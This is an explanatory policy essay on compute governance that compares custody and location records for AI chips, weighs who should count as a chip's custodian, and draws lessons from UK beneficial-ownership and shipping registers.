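# Tracking and verifying who is responsible for AI computing hardware

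## What is custody of AI hardware, and how does it differ from location?

AI chips are processors built for training or running large AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Developing such a model, or offering it to millions of people, takes thousands of these chips at once. Governments have begun to oversee AI development through the computing hardware it needs, an approach usually called compute governance. Its best-known instrument so far is the set of export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips from Chinese organisations.

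A government tracking AI chips can record each chip's location and its custody, meaning which organisation is responsible for it. People easily confuse the two because a chip normally sits in a building that belongs to somebody, but either can change without the other. The question is whether custody records alone would give a government enough visibility, and what registration, reporting and checking that would take.

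### Chips, servers and data centres

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use "AI chip" to mean a high-end data-centre chip intended for AI work, which excludes the processors in phones, cars and household appliances. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first developed to draw images on a screen. Gaming GPUs can be nearly as powerful as data-centre ones, but Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, excludes them because they exchange data with other chips more slowly. The speed of this exchange matters for training, the long computation that produces a model, because hundreds or thousands of chips work on one job for weeks or months.

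AI chips are rarely used alone. NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current server, holds eight GPUs. Its larger GB300 NVL72 fills a whole rack and joins 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in a single liquid-cooled system. Data centres house hundreds or thousands of these machines and provide their cooling, networking and power. Companies therefore mostly buy, ship and install servers, though an authority may want to count chips. In a record that lists each chip separately, the sale of one DGX B300 requires eight changes.

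Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why hardware is a good means of controlling AI. It is detectable, because a large AI data centre can cover several football fields and draws a great deal of electricity, although an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. And very few firms make it. The other ingredients of AI lack most of these properties. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

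The industry is still concentrated. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers five designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates separately that NVIDIA's chips make up over 60% of the total. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A record of who is responsible for AI chips would therefore cover a very large number of chips, but would list only a few companies for most of the computing power.

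### Two records for one server

For oversight, custody of a piece of hardware means that an identified organisation, the custodian, must answer to an authority for it. A custody record links a chip to its custodian, whereas a location record links it to a country, a site or an address. A car register, for example, records custody. It lists the person responsible for each vehicle and does not change when the car is parked elsewhere.

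Take an eight-GPU server that Company A owns and runs in its data centre in Dublin. The two records for it might look like this:

| | Custody record | Location record |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Eight chip numbers, each linked to Company A | Eight chip numbers, each linked to the Dublin site |
| What an official learns | Whom to question, inspect or penalise | Where to send an inspector, and whose laws apply there |
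| What is missing | The country, the site and the use of the chips | The responsible organisation and the use of the chips |
| When it must change | On a sale or other transfer, and when a chip is destroyed or retired | On every move that crosses the boundary the record uses |

The last row depends on how precise the location record is. If it lists only the country, Company A can move the server across Dublin without telling anyone. If it lists the address, or the position in a particular hall, routine maintenance may require an update. A custody record avoids this problem, but it can be hard to decide which organisation to name when one company owns the hardware, a second runs it and a third rents it.

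Now suppose that Company A moves the server to another of its data centres, in Frankfurt. The location record is out of date from when the server leaves the building until someone corrects it. The custody record needs no correction, because Company A is responsible for the eight chips both before and after the move, and an official with questions would still write to Company A. However, the custody record does not show that the chips have crossed a border, and some rules depend on which country they are in. If the second data centre were in a country to which Company A had no permission to send the chips, the move itself would be an offence, but the custody record would not reveal it.

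Suppose instead that Company A sells the server to Company B, which runs it from the same rack in Dublin. The sale involves no shipment or customs form, and the location record remains correct. An official who relied on that record would see no sign of the sale, although Company B now decides who may use the chips and for what. This time the custody record has to change, and if neither company reports the sale, the official will go on treating Company A as the responsible party.

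Many real events are messier than these two cases. An ordinary sale with delivery changes custody and location together. Diversion, the event that worries export officials most, also changes both, because a chip reaches a place, a holder or a use that its sale or licence did not allow. Nobody reports a diversion, so both records become out of date. An official who follows the location record won't find the chip there. The custody record still identifies an organisation that accepted responsibility for the chip and never passed it on, and the official can demand that this organisation explain where the chip went. A custody record therefore keeps some value even when it is out of date, which is a good reason to take custody seriously as an alternative to location.

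The value of a custody record depends on who the last recorded custodian is. A large cloud company has money, staff and a reputation to lose. If the custodian is a shell company set up for a single purchase and since dissolved, the official has little more than a name.

An authority can ask both who holds the hardware and where it is. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A single filing identifies the holder and the location on the day of the report, but it doesn't establish which of the two the authority must keep up to date afterwards, or for which it could accept less information.

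Even together, the two records don't show what the chips are being used for. Sastry and colleagues point out that a regulator who knows where large concentrations of chips are and who owns them still learns only a limited amount about their use, because the owners rent so much of the hardware to customers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) likewise warns that its figures track ownership, and that most developers of the most advanced AI do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, mainly rent from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. A site visit would not settle how the chips are used either because, as Shavit observes, training a model for a socially useful purpose requires the same hardware as training one for a criminal purpose, and the two differ at most in code and data.

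### From a directory of owners to a chain of custody

Custody records entered the debate in a 2023 paper by Shavit, then at Harvard, as one part of a larger scheme. The scheme was meant to let governments verify that nobody was breaking agreed rules on training large models, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies commitments on nuclear material. Each chip occasionally logs a trace of its activity, and inspectors read the logs from a random sample of a company's chips. This sampling works only if the inspectors know about all of the company's chips. Otherwise, the company could run a forbidden computation on a secret stockpile and present only its other chips for inspection.

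Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners. Monitoring would begin at the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could then make the necessary kind of chip, and would follow the silicon wafers through cutting and packaging to the final owner. If wafers or unfinished chips went missing on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible. The directory would list each chip's unique number with its owner, and would need updating whenever a chip was resold or damaged. The entry he describes contains no address. He includes inspecting data centres to discover chips only as a second layer of assurance.

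An essay in the magazine Asterisk, also from 2023, presented the proposal to general readers and shows how easily records of custody and location can be confused. It first describes compute governance as tracking the location of advanced chips, then as knowing who owns them, what they are doing and whether they are in a country that enforces the rules. The register it describes is a list of owners, which is updated when a chip changes hands. The essay later returns to location when it discusses using export controls to keep chips inside cooperating countries.

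Shavit needed to know which chips a company had in order to sample them. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers, and which auditors could also use to detect diversion and decide who was liable for it. Not all the co-authors favoured the idea. They presented it as one of several options, and asked how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse it and whether small-scale users could be exempt. Later that year, a report by Cheng for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, turned the idea into a proposal for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department. Makers would register their chips and later holders would report transfers.

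*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes responsibility central, defining a chain of custody as "a paper trail of who has responsibility" for an advanced chip. Belfield, who also co-authored the paper by Sastry and colleagues, draws on Cheng to apply Shavit's rule for missing wafers to finished chips: if a chip is diverted, the latest holder in the chain is responsible. The rule gives each company a strong reason to vet its buyers carefully and to report sales promptly, so that responsibility passes to the buyer. He would limit the scheme to the most advanced chips, which he estimates make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

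Belfield also separates custody from location more clearly than his predecessors, by placing them at different stages. Unique numbers and a register come first, followed by the chain of custody with random audits. Location verification comes in a later phase, as one of several security features that governments might require makers to build into the chips. Governments could in principle stop before that phase, though he does not suggest that they should. Belfield, Shavit, and Sastry and colleagues do not argue that custody could replace location, and anyone making that argument would have to combine elements of their proposals that were designed for other purposes.

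## What does a government need to know about AI hardware?

What a government needs to know about AI chips depends on why it is asking. An official tracing a smuggled server needs to know which company was last responsible for it, while one checking a treaty needs to know that the other side has declared all its chips. Custody records might be enough for one of these purposes and fall well short for the other, so comparing custody with location requires a standard for adequate visibility and a list of the purposes it has to serve.

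### Five tests of visibility

*OHGOOD*, a proposal on the LessWrong forum for a non-profit body that would keep a register of who controls AI chips, asks for a register that is accurate, up to date, mostly verifiable, international, and open to queries from states and others with a stake in compliance. These are the qualities of a good database. A government must also be able to do something with the answers, so adequate visibility depends on five tests:

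- Coverage: the share of the relevant chips that appear in the record at all.
- Accuracy: whether the entries are true, and whether anyone can check them.
- Timeliness: how soon the record reflects a change, and how soon an official can get an answer from it.
- Attribution: whether an entry leads to an organisation that has to answer for the chip.
- Ability to act: whether the authority can question, inspect or penalise that organisation, or stop the chips.

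How complete a government's records of AI chips need to be depends on their purpose. If a country has a million AI chips and its register lists 99% of them, 10,000 are missing. That gap hardly matters if the aim is to find the companies with the most computing power, but it could matter a great deal under a treaty that bans large training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. A later treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover any set of chips with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, about two servers' worth.

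Attribution can also be more or less strict. Epoch AI tries to describe which companies control the world's AI computing power, but says it assigns chip ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria. Its figures are good enough to show a minister who the largest holders are, but a prosecutor could not use them to fine anyone.

### Six purposes and their questions

| Purpose | What an official must find out | Type of question | Hardest test |
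|---|---|---|---|
| Finding who could train a frontier model | Which organisations can use enough chips at the same time | Who, how many | Coverage of the largest holders |
| Enforcing export limits | Whether each chip is in a permitted country and with a permitted holder | Where, who | Accuracy after the sale |
| Assigning liability for diversion | Which organisation last accepted responsibility for the chip | Who | Attribution |
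| Overseeing workloads | What the chips are computing, for whom and for how long | For what use, who, how many | Accuracy |
| Verifying a treaty | Whether a state has declared all its chips and uses them as agreed | How many, where, for what use | Coverage |
| Intervening in an emergency | Who can stop the chips at once, and which building to enter if nobody does | Who, where | Timeliness, ability to act |

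To find the organisations that could train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, a government needs to know how many chips each organisation has in total. A list of sites can mislead it, because a training run can be spread over several smaller clusters, possibly in different countries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) reports strong interest among developers in doing this. If a company had a fifth of the necessary chips in each of five countries, no national list would show that it could train a frontier model unless somebody added up the entries by company. The largest training runs take months, as Belfield notes, so a total that is a few weeks old would probably still be recent enough.

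Export limits depend on both which country a chip is in and who holds it, and governments have little information about either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can currently know where a chip is or who owns it after export. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, links the difficulty of targeting the controls well to the lack of reliable information available to exporters and Commerce Department officials.

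Assigning liability for diverted chips is the one purpose that custody records could serve almost on their own, but only once someone has noticed that a chip is missing. The records would not reveal this, because a company that has secretly sold a server would have the same entry as one that still has its chips.

To oversee workloads, a government needs to know what the chips compute, which it can't learn from their custody or location. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, which they call compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator logs what each chip did, and a verifier confirms entries that account for 7 million of those hours. That leaves at most 200,000 chip-hours for a hidden job, which the verifier can compare with the number a forbidden training run would need. Like Shavit's sampling, the method fails if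 the company has undeclared chips.

A treaty needs especially broad coverage of AI hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Scher and Thiergart assume that the other party may be a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Domestic regulators mostly deal with companies, which have less money to spend on cheating and more to lose by it, so a record that is good enough for a domestic regulator could be far too weak for a treaty.

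In an emergency, such as a computation that officials believe they must stop within hours, the quickest option is to telephone whoever operates the chips. If the operator refuses or does not answer, officials need to know which building to enter and where its power comes from. Belfield discusses a possible alternative in which each chip needs a regularly renewed, cryptographically signed approval to keep working. An authority could then stop a chip by withholding approval, without knowing where the chip was, but chipmakers would first have to develop the necessary security features and build them in.

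Researchers have worked much more on how to measure location than on which of these purposes require it. The paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which came out of a workshop in August 2024, lists eight open questions about location verification, on matters such as accuracy near countries under export controls, false-alarm rates, the protection of secret keys inside chips, and data centres without an internet connection. None of them is about whether an authority that already knows a chip's custodian also needs to know the chip's location. Reuel and colleagues likewise have separate headings for verifying a chip's location and its workload, but none for verifying its owner.

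### The argument for custody

Rules bind organisations, and a government can order, fine or prosecute a company, often even when the company's servers are abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) bases this on the nationality principle of international law, under which a state may claim jurisdiction over its own companies' conduct abroad. A government therefore has some power over a foreign data centre if one of its own companies operates it, and that company could keep records and enforce rules there on the government's behalf.

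To estimate how far this hold extends, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and looked up each operator's nationality. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the researchers use as a proxy for computing power. Among projects with reported AI applications, the US share by value was 56%. If the sample is roughly representative, the US government could reach about half of this foreign capacity through American companies, without knowing where any of the data centres are. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control. Several governments may claim authority over the same data centre, and which of them prevails depends on their power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

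People can also use chips remotely, so knowing a chip's location does little to identify who benefits from it. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, imagines a GPU in a Singapore server that could be running regional cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer was writing against the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require location checks on exported chips.

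A 2025 article for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, supports the bill but concedes that location data cannot fully determine how someone uses a chip. It says officials must also look at corporate ownership, senior leadership, past patterns of diversion and the controls on cloud access. Its example is a chip that stays in a permitted country, such as Malaysia, but ends up in a hostile organisation's data centre. A location check would not detect this. A custody record would help if it showed who controlled the local company. However, custody records are also less useful when chips are used remotely, because the custodian of a rented chip is often not the organisation using it.

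Another premise is that location data is sensitive. Hoefer argues that a tracking system would become a target for hackers and would expose the location of sensitive sites more than it protected them. O'Gara and colleagues observe that governments and militaries also develop AI, and that information about their capabilities is particularly sensitive. A custody register need not contain addresses, and Scher and Thiergart note that a remote check might reveal only a chip's general location. Naming a country reveals much less than giving a street address. But a register without addresses would still need strong protection, because the number of chips a defence ministry is responsible for is also a secret worth stealing.

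The last premise is that Belfield's rule, which makes the latest holder responsible for a diverted chip, gives each holder a reason to guard its chips before any are diverted. A location check can detect a diversion only after the chip has moved.

This incentive is weaker when the authority has little power over the holder. Cheng's report for Convergence Analysis, *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, finds US precedents for requiring American organisations to report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for enforcing reports of transfers between two foreign organisations. The US government could threaten to deny American supplies, including future chips, to organisations that refuse to report, but Cheng expects substantial objections from allies. In objecting to location tracking, Hoefer argues that smuggling networks already hide the final users behind third countries and complicated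 financing. This problem applies at least as much to a register of custodians.

Hoefer urges Congress to monitor who acquires high-end chips, how buyers use them and whether they are likely to divert them, which comes close to the case for tracking custody. He recommends better vetting of customers, tighter oversight of resellers, closer monitoring of cloud services and diplomacy with allies. He does not propose a custody register or explain how officials would know whether a well-vetted buyer still had the chips a year later.

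### The argument for location

Jurisdiction depends mainly on territory. A German company must follow Irish law at its data centre in Ireland. Richardson and colleagues describe this territorial principle as the common basis for claims over data centres, and the nationality principle as the less common one. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Hawkins and colleagues that separates three levels of national sovereignty over computing power: the territory where the hardware is located, the nationality of the service provider, and the nationality of the chip's vendor. A custody record can show the provider's nationality, and a chip's number can identify the vendor, but neither shows where the hardware is.

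Treaty proposals depend even more on where hardware is located. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require domestic authorities to locate and secure all relevant hardware within their borders, and would bring the chips together in monitored facilities. A state could not meet that obligation with only a list of its own companies, because those companies may keep chips abroad and foreign companies may keep chips in its territory.

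Inspectors also need to know where the chips are, which Scher and Thiergart consider often a necessary step towards verifying anything else about them. In the version of their plan that needs no new technology, each country first declares its data centres and counts the AI chips in them. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the chips is present. Where visits are too infrequent to catch chips that someone moves and uses in between, the plan adds cameras and perimeter controls. The plan's register records both owner and location.

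An authority that records only who has custody of the chips could ask the custodian for their address on the day of an inspection. That may be enough with a cooperative company, but a dishonest one could use the notice to bring borrowed chips into the building, or name one site and hide another. Relying on custody records therefore works better for domestic regulation than for a treaty between rivals.

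The most serious difficulty in tracking custody is confirming that a company still has the chips it claims to hold, which requires an inspection or other evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a full chain of custody, with registration at manufacture, a central database and audits, but warns that without routine and credible verification such systems risk becoming "symbolic rather than operational". Its database would record where each chip is used, so that software could raise an alert if a chip registered to one laboratory began to report activity from another region. It is also hard for outsiders to identify custodians. Richardson and colleagues could not find an operator for 53% of the projects in their sample, which made up 36% of the sample's value.

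Physical inspection is slow and expensive. According to the Atlantic Council article, BIS had a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, and end-use inspections have historically covered less than 1% of goods. Automatic location checks could in principle reach every exported chip that supports them. O'Gara and colleagues think the checks could also help companies by letting chip owners show cheaply that they still have their chips. On this view, a location check supports the custody record, because a chip that responds from its expected site has probably not been smuggled.

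However, an owner can give evidence that it still has its chips without giving their address. Reuel and colleagues suggest giving a large group of chips a computing puzzle that they could finish in time only if they were all in one data centre. Finishing in time would suggest that the owner had not resold or scattered the chips, but would not by itself reveal where they were.

Scher and Thiergart allow that a regulator might one day not need to know where chips are. If chips contained secure mechanisms for licensing their operation, the regulator could govern them remotely. In November 2024 they estimated that such mechanisms were at least two years away. Until the mechanisms exist, their plan depends on inspectors who can enter the data centres and count the chips.

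## Who is the custodian when owner, operator and user differ?

A custody record must name a custodian, and published proposals differ on who that should be. Shavit's directory lists owners, while Belfield assigns responsibility to the latest holder. Scher and Thiergart would have "AI chip owners / data center operators" register their chips, but don't specify which of the two must do it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a register built on reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a record of who controls each chip.

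When one company is the owner, operator and user, it is the custodian under any definition. Google, for example, owns and runs AI chips of its own design and trains its models on them. But OpenAI rents chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A cloud company may in turn lease its chips from a finance firm and rent data center space from a landlord. The user, the cloud company, the finance firm and the landlord can then each have a claim to be the custodian of the same server.

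### Five candidates

- Title holder: the organisation that legally owns the chip.
- Physical possessor: whoever has the chip in its building, vehicle or workshop.
- Operator: the organisation with administrative control, which can admit and remove users, reinstall the machine's software and shut it down.
- Tenant: the customer that rents the computing power.
- Ultimate parent: the company at the top of the ownership chain above any of the others.

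These candidates have different kinds of control. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, separates legal sovereignty, which rests on jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. Cruzes is mainly concerned with regions and nations, but the distinction also fits companies. A title holder has legal control of a chip and can sell it or sue to get it back. An operator has operational control and can quickly tell an official how many chips are running. A finance firm that owns the same chips may be able to show the official only a contract.

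### Hard cases

Many companies keep their servers in someone else's data center. The landlord supplies power, cooling and guards, and the customer runs the machines, often inside a locked cage. If the custodian were whoever physically holds the chips, the landlord would be responsible for chips that it can't log in to and may never have counted. The register would also list a data center with ten customers, each with 1,000 chips, as one holder of 10,000, although no customer could use more than its own 1,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make such arrangements more common. Owners could still own their chips, but clusters with less computing power than 1,000 H100s would have to move into a limited number of monitored facilities.

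Under the title test, the custodian can depend on how the chips were financed. Suppose a cloud company needs 5,000 chips and cannot pay for them all at once. It can lease them from a finance firm, which then normally holds the title, or it can buy them with a loan secured on the chips and normally hold the title itself. The same engineers run the same machines either way, but the custodian is the finance firm under the lease and the cloud company under the loan. If the cloud company stops repaying the loan, the lender may be entitled to seize and sell the chips, and it may not know how to vet a buyer.

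Investors sometimes create a company to hold a single cluster. The company may have no staff, and a contractor may do all the work. Its ultimate parent, if it has one, would be a better organisation to hold responsible. A joint venture in which two firms hold 40% each and a third holds 20%, for example, has no ultimate parent.

Whether a sub-lease changes the operator depends on what the parties hand over. Suppose a cloud company leases 1,000 chips and passes 400 of them to a second cloud company, which rents them to an AI developer. If the second company received the administrator accounts, it now operates the 400 chips. The first company is still the operator if it gave the second only the right to run jobs on them, which makes the second company a tenant. Either contract may be called a lease. The forum proposal *OHGOOD* lists renting as a register event separate from a transfer of ownership.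 There can be further layers below the tenant because, as *Beyond Training* points out, the developer that trains a model is often not the company that runs it for users. Some of these arrangements last only hours, so checks on tenants need a different system from a chip register.

A chip in transit has no operator or tenant, and it may pass through several companies before anyone switches it on. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from the chip designer, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some from resellers, which usually buy from a distributor. Under a possession test, every carrier and warehouse would need an entry in the record. But leaving this period out would be risky. Avellar and Grunewald note that location checks based on network delay cannot begin until the chips are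 running in a data centre, so they would not detect a diversion in transit.

Repairs raise the same question for smaller numbers of chips. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that a US supercomputing centre physically replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year. At that rate, a company with a million chips would replace about 4,500 a year. Each broken chip goes to a workshop, the manufacturer or a scrap dealer, and its replacement has a different ID number.

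In the last case, the owner is insolvent, and a court typically appoints an administrator or liquidator to take charge of its property. The company may still hold title for months, but its directors can no longer sell the chips, and the engineers who know the passwords may leave. Lenders and leasing firms want their money or their hardware back, which favours a quick sale. The custodian is then a company that cannot act for itself under the title test, and possibly a team that no longer exists under the operator test.

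### One name or several

The operator is the best candidate in these cases, but a register that named only the operator would miss important changes. Suppose Company A sells a cluster to Company B and stays on under contract to run it. The register would not change, because the operator is the same, even though Company B can now decide who uses the chips. A register of legal owners would record the sale, but officials who used it to trace leased chips would be led to finance firms. A register of ultimate parent companies would name organisations with money and legal staff, but an official with an urgent question would first have to find the right subsidiary. A register of tenants would have no entry for idle chips.

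Naming several parties fills these gaps but adds paperwork. How much it adds depends heavily on the register's design. The takeover of a company with 500,000 chips would require 500,000 corrections if the register stored the ultimate parent separately for every chip, but only one if it stored the parent once, in the company's own entry. Several parties will also sometimes file contradictory reports, and officials must then spend staff time finding out which is right. But a contradiction can be a useful warning, for instance when an owner reports a sale and the operator reports no change.

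The more serious problem is that it becomes unclear who is responsible. If the owner, the operator and the parent must all report a missing chip, each can assume that another has done so and later blame the others. US export law already has a related problem. Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server builders are not liable for what happens after distributors or resellers sell the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. A seller must make inquiries if there are warning signs, and it must not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too, but tracing a chip they have resold may require company records and inspections abroad. In such a case BIS must establish what a company knew. If one organisation had accepted responsibility for the chip, BIS would only have to establish that the chip was missing and whose name was last in the record.

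### Beneficial owners and shell companies

All this assumes that the legal name in the register belongs to a real business. A buyer that wants to hide can use a shell company, which exists legally but has little or no activity of its own. Its beneficial owners are the people or firms who actually control it, through shares, voting rights or private agreements. They may hold it through a chain of other companies in several countries, or pay a nominee to appear as the owner on paper.

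Suppose a shell company buys 2,000 chips, registers them correctly and becomes their custodian. A year later, its shareholder sells the company to a buyer that could not lawfully have bought the chips. No chips have been sold, and the title holder, operator and data centre are unchanged. A register that listed only legal names would still be accurate, even though a forbidden buyer now controlled the chips. Share sales must therefore be reportable, as hardware sales are.

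Ownership also matters because US licence requirements for advanced chips can depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, as BTW Media's *US closes offshore AI chip loophole* reports. Even a very large importer's ultimate parent can be hard to identify. The research group C4ADS (2026) describes "a web of ultimate beneficial owners" behind Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware.

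Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters collect more information in high-risk cases, including the buyer's parent companies, beneficial owners and shareholding percentages. Commercial software would then search corporate filings for links to restricted organisations. They rate this method moderately effective, because a search of incomplete or outdated data can miss an owner behind a complicated corporate structure. They also stress that it screens buyers before export and cannot monitor them afterwards. It would not reveal the share sale in the example, which happened a year after the chips arrived.

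### What company and ship registers have shown

Governments have tried to record beneficial owners before, and the United Kingdom's public register provides the longest run of evidence. Since 2016, UK companies have had to declare their "people with significant control", in most cases anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. For years the registrar, Companies House, had no power to verify these filings. Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK’s public beneficial ownership register* reports that the online form at first accepted any date of birth, so 2,160 owners gave 2016 as their birth year, and some dates were as late as 9988. Companies House then added a prompt for implausible ages.

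High coverage did not make the register reliable. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that 87% of companies, almost 3.6 million, had named at least one beneficial owner, but that thousands had filed highly suspicious entries or had not complied. The following year it counted 336,224 companies that declared no beneficial owner, 487 that were part of circular structures, in which companies own one another in a ring, and 6,711 whose owner controlled more than 100 companies, a sign of a likely nominee. At one London address, several companies appeared to have owners under the age of two. Some of the companies that declared no owner may have been truthful, since a firm with many small shareholders can have no one above the threshold.

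The British rules also let some declarations stop partway up the chain. Open Ownership notes that a company may name the first company above it that has its own disclosure duties, instead of a person. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, found that 4% of the 6.5 million recorded relationships led to such an intermediary, which leaves about 260,000 links that an official would have to follow further. A chip register could avoid this by requiring the name of the ultimate parent from the start.

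Britain began to require identity checks on 18 November 2025. In about the first six months, Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance, when the register held 5.5 million companies (Spotlight on Corruption, *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, 2026). By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing (ABC Money, *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks*, 2026). Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, 83% of those on the register, and the process had led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data. These appointments are roles, and one person may hold several (Biometric Update, *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year*).

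A government can therefore check millions of names within a year. These checks confirm that a person exists and is who they claim to be, but not that the person really controls the company, so a nominee with a valid passport can pass. The checks also left out some of the structures most useful for concealment. Spotlight on Corruption found that in June 2026 the government still had no timetable for covering limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, or the officers of corporate shareholders. In August, Mondaq's *Company Law* reported that checks on people who file documents on a company's behalf had been delayed again, to November 2027 at the earliest.

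In the first UK prosecutions over directors' identity verification, a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307 in September 2026. C4ADS's figures for restricted NVIDIA chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought imply a price of about $30,000 each, so the largest fine, roughly $400, is less than 2% of the price of one chip. One of the convictions is still a useful model for a chip register. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* describes a director, Marc Dillon, who had verified his own identity but had not taken reasonable steps to stop an unverified colleague from acting as a director. A chip register could similarly make the custodian answerable for the accuracy of the other names in its entry.

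The United States has moved the other way. On 11 August 2026 the Treasury permanently stopped requiring US companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, its financial-crime unit, and announced that it would delete the information US persons had already filed. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The rule took effect when it was published on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). An American chip register could therefore not use that database to identify a domestic buyer's owners, and BIS would have to collect the information itself. This matters much more for a small, little-known private company than for Amazon or Microsoft,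 whose shares trade publicly.

Shipping regulators faced the problem of divided control much earlier. A cargo ship's registered owner is often a company that owns no other ship, and the ship flies the flag of a country where that company does no business, while a separate firm hires the crew and maintains the vessel. Since 1998, the International Safety Management Code, which first applied to passenger ships, tankers and some other types, has made one "Company" responsible for a ship's safe operation. The Company is the owner, or a manager or charterer that has taken over responsibility for running the ship and agreed to the duties that come with it. Since 2004, most large ships on international voyages have also had to carry a continuous record of their current and past registered owners and Companies, so inspectors know whom to ask about a defective lifeboat. But the record does not have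 to name the beneficial owner, and outsiders struggle to identify the owners of many of the tankers that have carried Russian oil since 2022.

### A workable definition

The shipping rule suggests how a register could hold one party responsible while naming several. For AI hardware, the custodian of a chip might be defined as the one organisation that has accepted in the register the duty to answer for it. That organisation would have to be able to count the chip, produce it for inspection and shut it down if it is running, either directly or through an operator it can instruct by contract. Linked entries would name the owner, the operator and the ultimate parent, even where two or more of these are the same company.

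The custodian reports transfers and losses and keeps the linked entries correct. The owner confirms the custodian's name and reports any sale or repossession. The operator gives inspectors access and chip counts. The ultimate parent reports changes of control and pays if the custodian cannot. Custody passes only when the new custodian accepts it, so each chip always has exactly one custodian. In an insolvency, however, the law would have to transfer custody without this acceptance, on the day the court appoints someone to manage it.

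| Hard case | Custodian | What the linked entries add |
|---|---|---|
| Rented hall | The customer that runs the servers | The customer's ultimate parent; the landlord has no entry |
| Leased chips | The company that runs them | The finance firm, as owner |
| Pledged chips | The borrower, until a lender that seizes the chips accepts custody | The borrower, as owner |
| Company created for one cluster | The contractor that runs the cluster, or a parent firm that can instruct it | The cluster company, as owner, and every firm with a large share in it |
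| Sub-lease | Whichever cloud company has the administrator accounts | The original owner |
| Transit | The sender, until the receiver confirms the chip numbers | The buyer, if title has already passed |
| Repair | The organisation that sent the chip away | The owner, if it is a different company |
| Insolvent owner that ran its own chips | The administrator or liquidator | The insolvent company, as owner |

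The strongest objection to this definition is that the parties to a deal can choose their custodian by contract, and have good reason to choose the company with the least to lose. A small firm with three engineers and the administrator passwords would qualify. It could sign for 20,000 chips, follow its client's instructions and dissolve when an inspector asked where the chips had gone. The register would have named the correct custodian throughout, but the client that made the decisions would never have been accountable for them.

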